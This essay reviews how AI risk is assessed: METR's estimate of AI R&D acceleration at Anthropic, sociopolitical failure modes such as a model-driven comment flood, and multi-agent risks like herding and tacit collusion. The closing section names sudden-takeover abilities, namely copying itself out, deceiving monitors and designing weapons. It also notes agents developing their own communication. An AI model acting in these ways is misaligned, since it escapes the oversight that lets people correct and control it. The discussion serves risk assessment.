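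In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR went further than a review and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On one benchmark index, the growth rate for Anthropic's models was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included all developers.

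An outside author may not be independent. METR took no payment, but Anthropic decided what the public could see and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also had the right to veto an October review of the report's misalignment section, though it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). An evaluator that hopes to return next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

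There is also some evidence that METR followed the data. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Companies can also be more candid than they have to be. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the August report for including a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

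Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If that information could do so, publishing everything would have made the assessment easier to check but also sped up the race between developers. Even the headline figure may speed it up somewhat, because a rival that believes Anthropic has doubled its pace has a reason to spend more.

The public reacted quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and he supported a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

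Regulators will probably read that statement as a warning, but investors may read it as a reason to buy shares. A company therefore has a motive to understate its acceleration to avoid possible new obligations, and a motive to advertise it to attract investment. Nobody has measured how much METR's assessment changed investment or rivals' plans. To measure such effects, assessors could write down their expected reactions before publishing and compare them with what happens. They could also give the redacted evidence to a regulator, who could check the conclusions without helping a competing developer.

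Some reactions to an assessment are useful. For example, after reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in the ways the review anticipated.

### A flooded public agency

Two groups of researchers have tried to assess society-wide risks directly. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., February 2026) describes "sociopolitical risks", which are threats to a society's capacity to work out what it wants and to achieve it through institutions that answer to the public. The paper describes government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, complaints and requests, institutions turn these into decisions, and citizens respond to the decisions. AI could break the loop at any of these points even if every model behaved well.

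They identified six ways this could happen. A longer version in March, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, added power concentration. It also considered to what extent better alignment, meaning better methods for making models behave as intended, would solve each problem.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who use similar models come to describe problems in similar ways | Partly, but current methods help to cause it |
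| Belief reinforcement | Chatbots that try to please their users harden the users' views | Partly, but current methods help to cause it |
| Congested bureaucracy | Acceptable submissions outnumber what officials can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check it | Only at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct or challenge a decision | Partly, if models' explanations become reliable |
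| Normative centralisation | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | Not by itself, since it happens when a model follows its developer's rules |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI providers more | No |

The evidence for these risks is uneven. For belief reinforcement, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 900-person experiment in which giving GPT-4 personal data about a user raised the odds of agreement by more than 80 percent. A much larger persuasion study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring added very little. If so, private chatbots may harden people's views less than the paper suggests, though a single conversation can't show the effect of years of flattery.

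Congested bureaucracy is the clearest case for system-level evaluation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast one toxic reply, which a developer can fix, with a million submissions that are each acceptable but together overwhelm an agency. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

A health agency proposes a rule and invites comments. Ten officials can each read 20 comments a day, so the 4,000 comments that a typical proposal attracts take them 20 working days, well within the legal limit of 60. A developer tests its model with 1,000 requests for help writing to the agency. Every reply is polite and accurate, so the model passes.

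A trade association then uses the model to write 96,000 different comments and submits them in the names of members who have agreed to this. The agency now has 100,000 comments, which would take 500 working days to read. Its officials can read 12,000 of them, or 12 percent, within the time limit.

Five of the original 4,000 comments are from nurses who noticed a dangerous mistake in the rule. Before the flood, the officials would have read all five. If they now choose comments at random, the chance that they read none of the five and miss the mistake is 0.88⁵, or about 53 percent. This risk arises even though none of the model's replies was false or harmful.

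Suppose the agency buys a filter that removes 95 percent of the association's comments and 5 percent of everyone else's. That leaves 8,600 comments, which the officials can read in 43 days, and they will almost certainly see at least one of the nurses' warnings. But if the filter works by recognising AI writing, and the nurses also used a chatbot, each warning has a 95 percent chance of being removed. The chance of losing all five is about 77 percent, which is higher than if the officials read comments at random.

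The association can also respond to the filter by sending ten times as many comments. Then 48,000 would get through, again far more than the officials can read. The agency might then demand identity checks or a complicated form. As Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out, such hurdles favour people with money and staff, so the association would probably cope better than the nurses.

Real agencies have faced similar floods of requests and comments without language models being involved. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff away from running elections. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The commission still voted that December. Officials may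 be more likely to start ignoring comments than to stop making decisions, and the first failure is harder to notice.

Officials at a real agency would be less helpless than those at the invented one, because they could telephone a nurses' union, hold a hearing or search the comments for words such as "overdose". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to find out how much such measures help by testing public channels as "systems under load". A tester could copy the agency's procedure, plant a few important warnings among a growing number of submissions, and record the volume at which officials begin to miss them. The same method would also test whether giving the officials an AI assistant solved the problem or only changed whose comments were discarded.

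One objection is that societies will adapt to AI, as they did to the printing press. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI leaves less time to adapt and may weaken the institutions that would have to do it. But one of their own examples shows that AI can also help institutions respond. In 2024, Taiwan asked 447 randomly chosen citizens to discuss fake advertisements that used AI to impersonate public figures. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, a law followed with support from several parties, and within a year such advertisements had fallen by 94 percent. Fake advertisements are easier to act against than power concentration, though, since almost nobody wants them.

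### Scenarios for interacting AI

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by three researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer FOKUS institute, is about AI agents that affect each other. The researchers choose a domain, draw its agents and what passes between them, and then look for outcomes that no single agent would produce. They invented a graphical language, Agentology, for these drawings. They give each risk a name and an abstract description so that people working on other domains can look for it too.

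Analysis of an electricity network in which AI agents trade power identified four patterns: herding, tacit collusion on price, chaotic markets caused by differences between agents, and communication that the agents develop among themselves. Analysis of a welfare system identified one, implicit social scoring, in which agents come to rate people although nobody set up a rating system.

Another invented example illustrates herding. Suppose 100,000 homes each have an agent that charges a battery at 5 kilowatts whenever the electricity price falls below a certain level. A test in one home would show a lower bill and a negligible effect on the network. When the price drops for everyone, the agents add 500 megawatts of demand at once, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. An engineer who saw this on a diagram could program the agents to wait a random number of minutes before charging.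 Slight randomness in Shirado and Christakis's bots similarly helped groups solve their colour puzzle.

The method can reveal such problems before anyone builds the network, which field studies can't do. It covers some of the multi-agent risks listed by Hammond and colleagues, but concentrates on harm to large parts of society. But a plausible diagram does not show that the outcome is likely. The Fraunhofer researchers define risk by both the probability of an event and the extent of its impact, but scenarios mainly help assess the impact, and the researchers call their work exploratory. They also cite social media's contribution to steadily rising polarisation as a prominent example of slow systemic harm, although experiments and comparisons between countries give that claim only mixed support.

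### Probability, scope and sudden takeover

Neither Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues nor the Fraunhofer team gives a numerical probability for the outcomes they describe. This is a weakness because governments have to choose between risks. Company assessments are only slightly better. A rating of "low" is not a probability, and METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below the factor of 2 that Anthropic and METR were discussing.

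The approach can produce thresholds more easily than probabilities. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose Institutional Safety Levels, which would tie safeguards to what an institution uses AI for. A court that moved from using AI to draft internal research memos to using it to recommend bail, for example, would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human approve each decision and offer an appeal. A load test can also produce a threshold, such as the 12,000 comments that the invented agency can read in time. But each threshold applies to one court or agency, and nobody knows how to combine thousands of them into a probability of human extinction. The approach is therefore more useful for deciding what to test and repair than for forecasting.

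Another complaint is that the approach stretches the idea of existential risk to cover bad administration. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mostly avoid this because they treat sociopolitical risks as distinct from existential ones. The complaint applies better to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in which many ordinary harms are steps toward a collapse. A defender could reply that some ordinary harms are risk factors. For example, if the flooded agency licensed laboratories working on dangerous pathogens, its failure could make a catastrophe more likely.

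The reply works only when someone can describe how the harm would lead to catastrophe and why humanity would not recover. An assessor could require that description before counting a harm as part of existential risk. Robodebt would then count as a grave injustice and as evidence about how institutions correct errors, but not as an existential risk. This would also protect people who suffer ordinary harms, whose claim to help shouldn't depend on whether their case might contribute to extinction.

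The approach is least useful for assessing the risk of a sudden AI takeover. Whether a model can copy itself to outside computers, deceive its monitors or design a weapon is mainly a technical question, which studies of newsrooms or welfare offices will not answer. Social correction may also be far too slow. Robodebt lasted more than four years, while the AI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem took 88 hours. If an AI system could seize control within days, courts and elections would do little to stop it once it had started.

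Sociologists can still contribute to such a threat model, mainly on what happens before the takeover. They can study whether competition leads a company to skip a test, whether an engineer who sees a warning feels able to stop a training run, and whether the company's customers could manage without the system if someone had to switch it off. Anthropic's eleven months without filters show that a safeguard can exist and still not run. Evaluators would miss such a failure if they tested only the model, but those tests are still needed because a study of the company alone could miss what the model can do.
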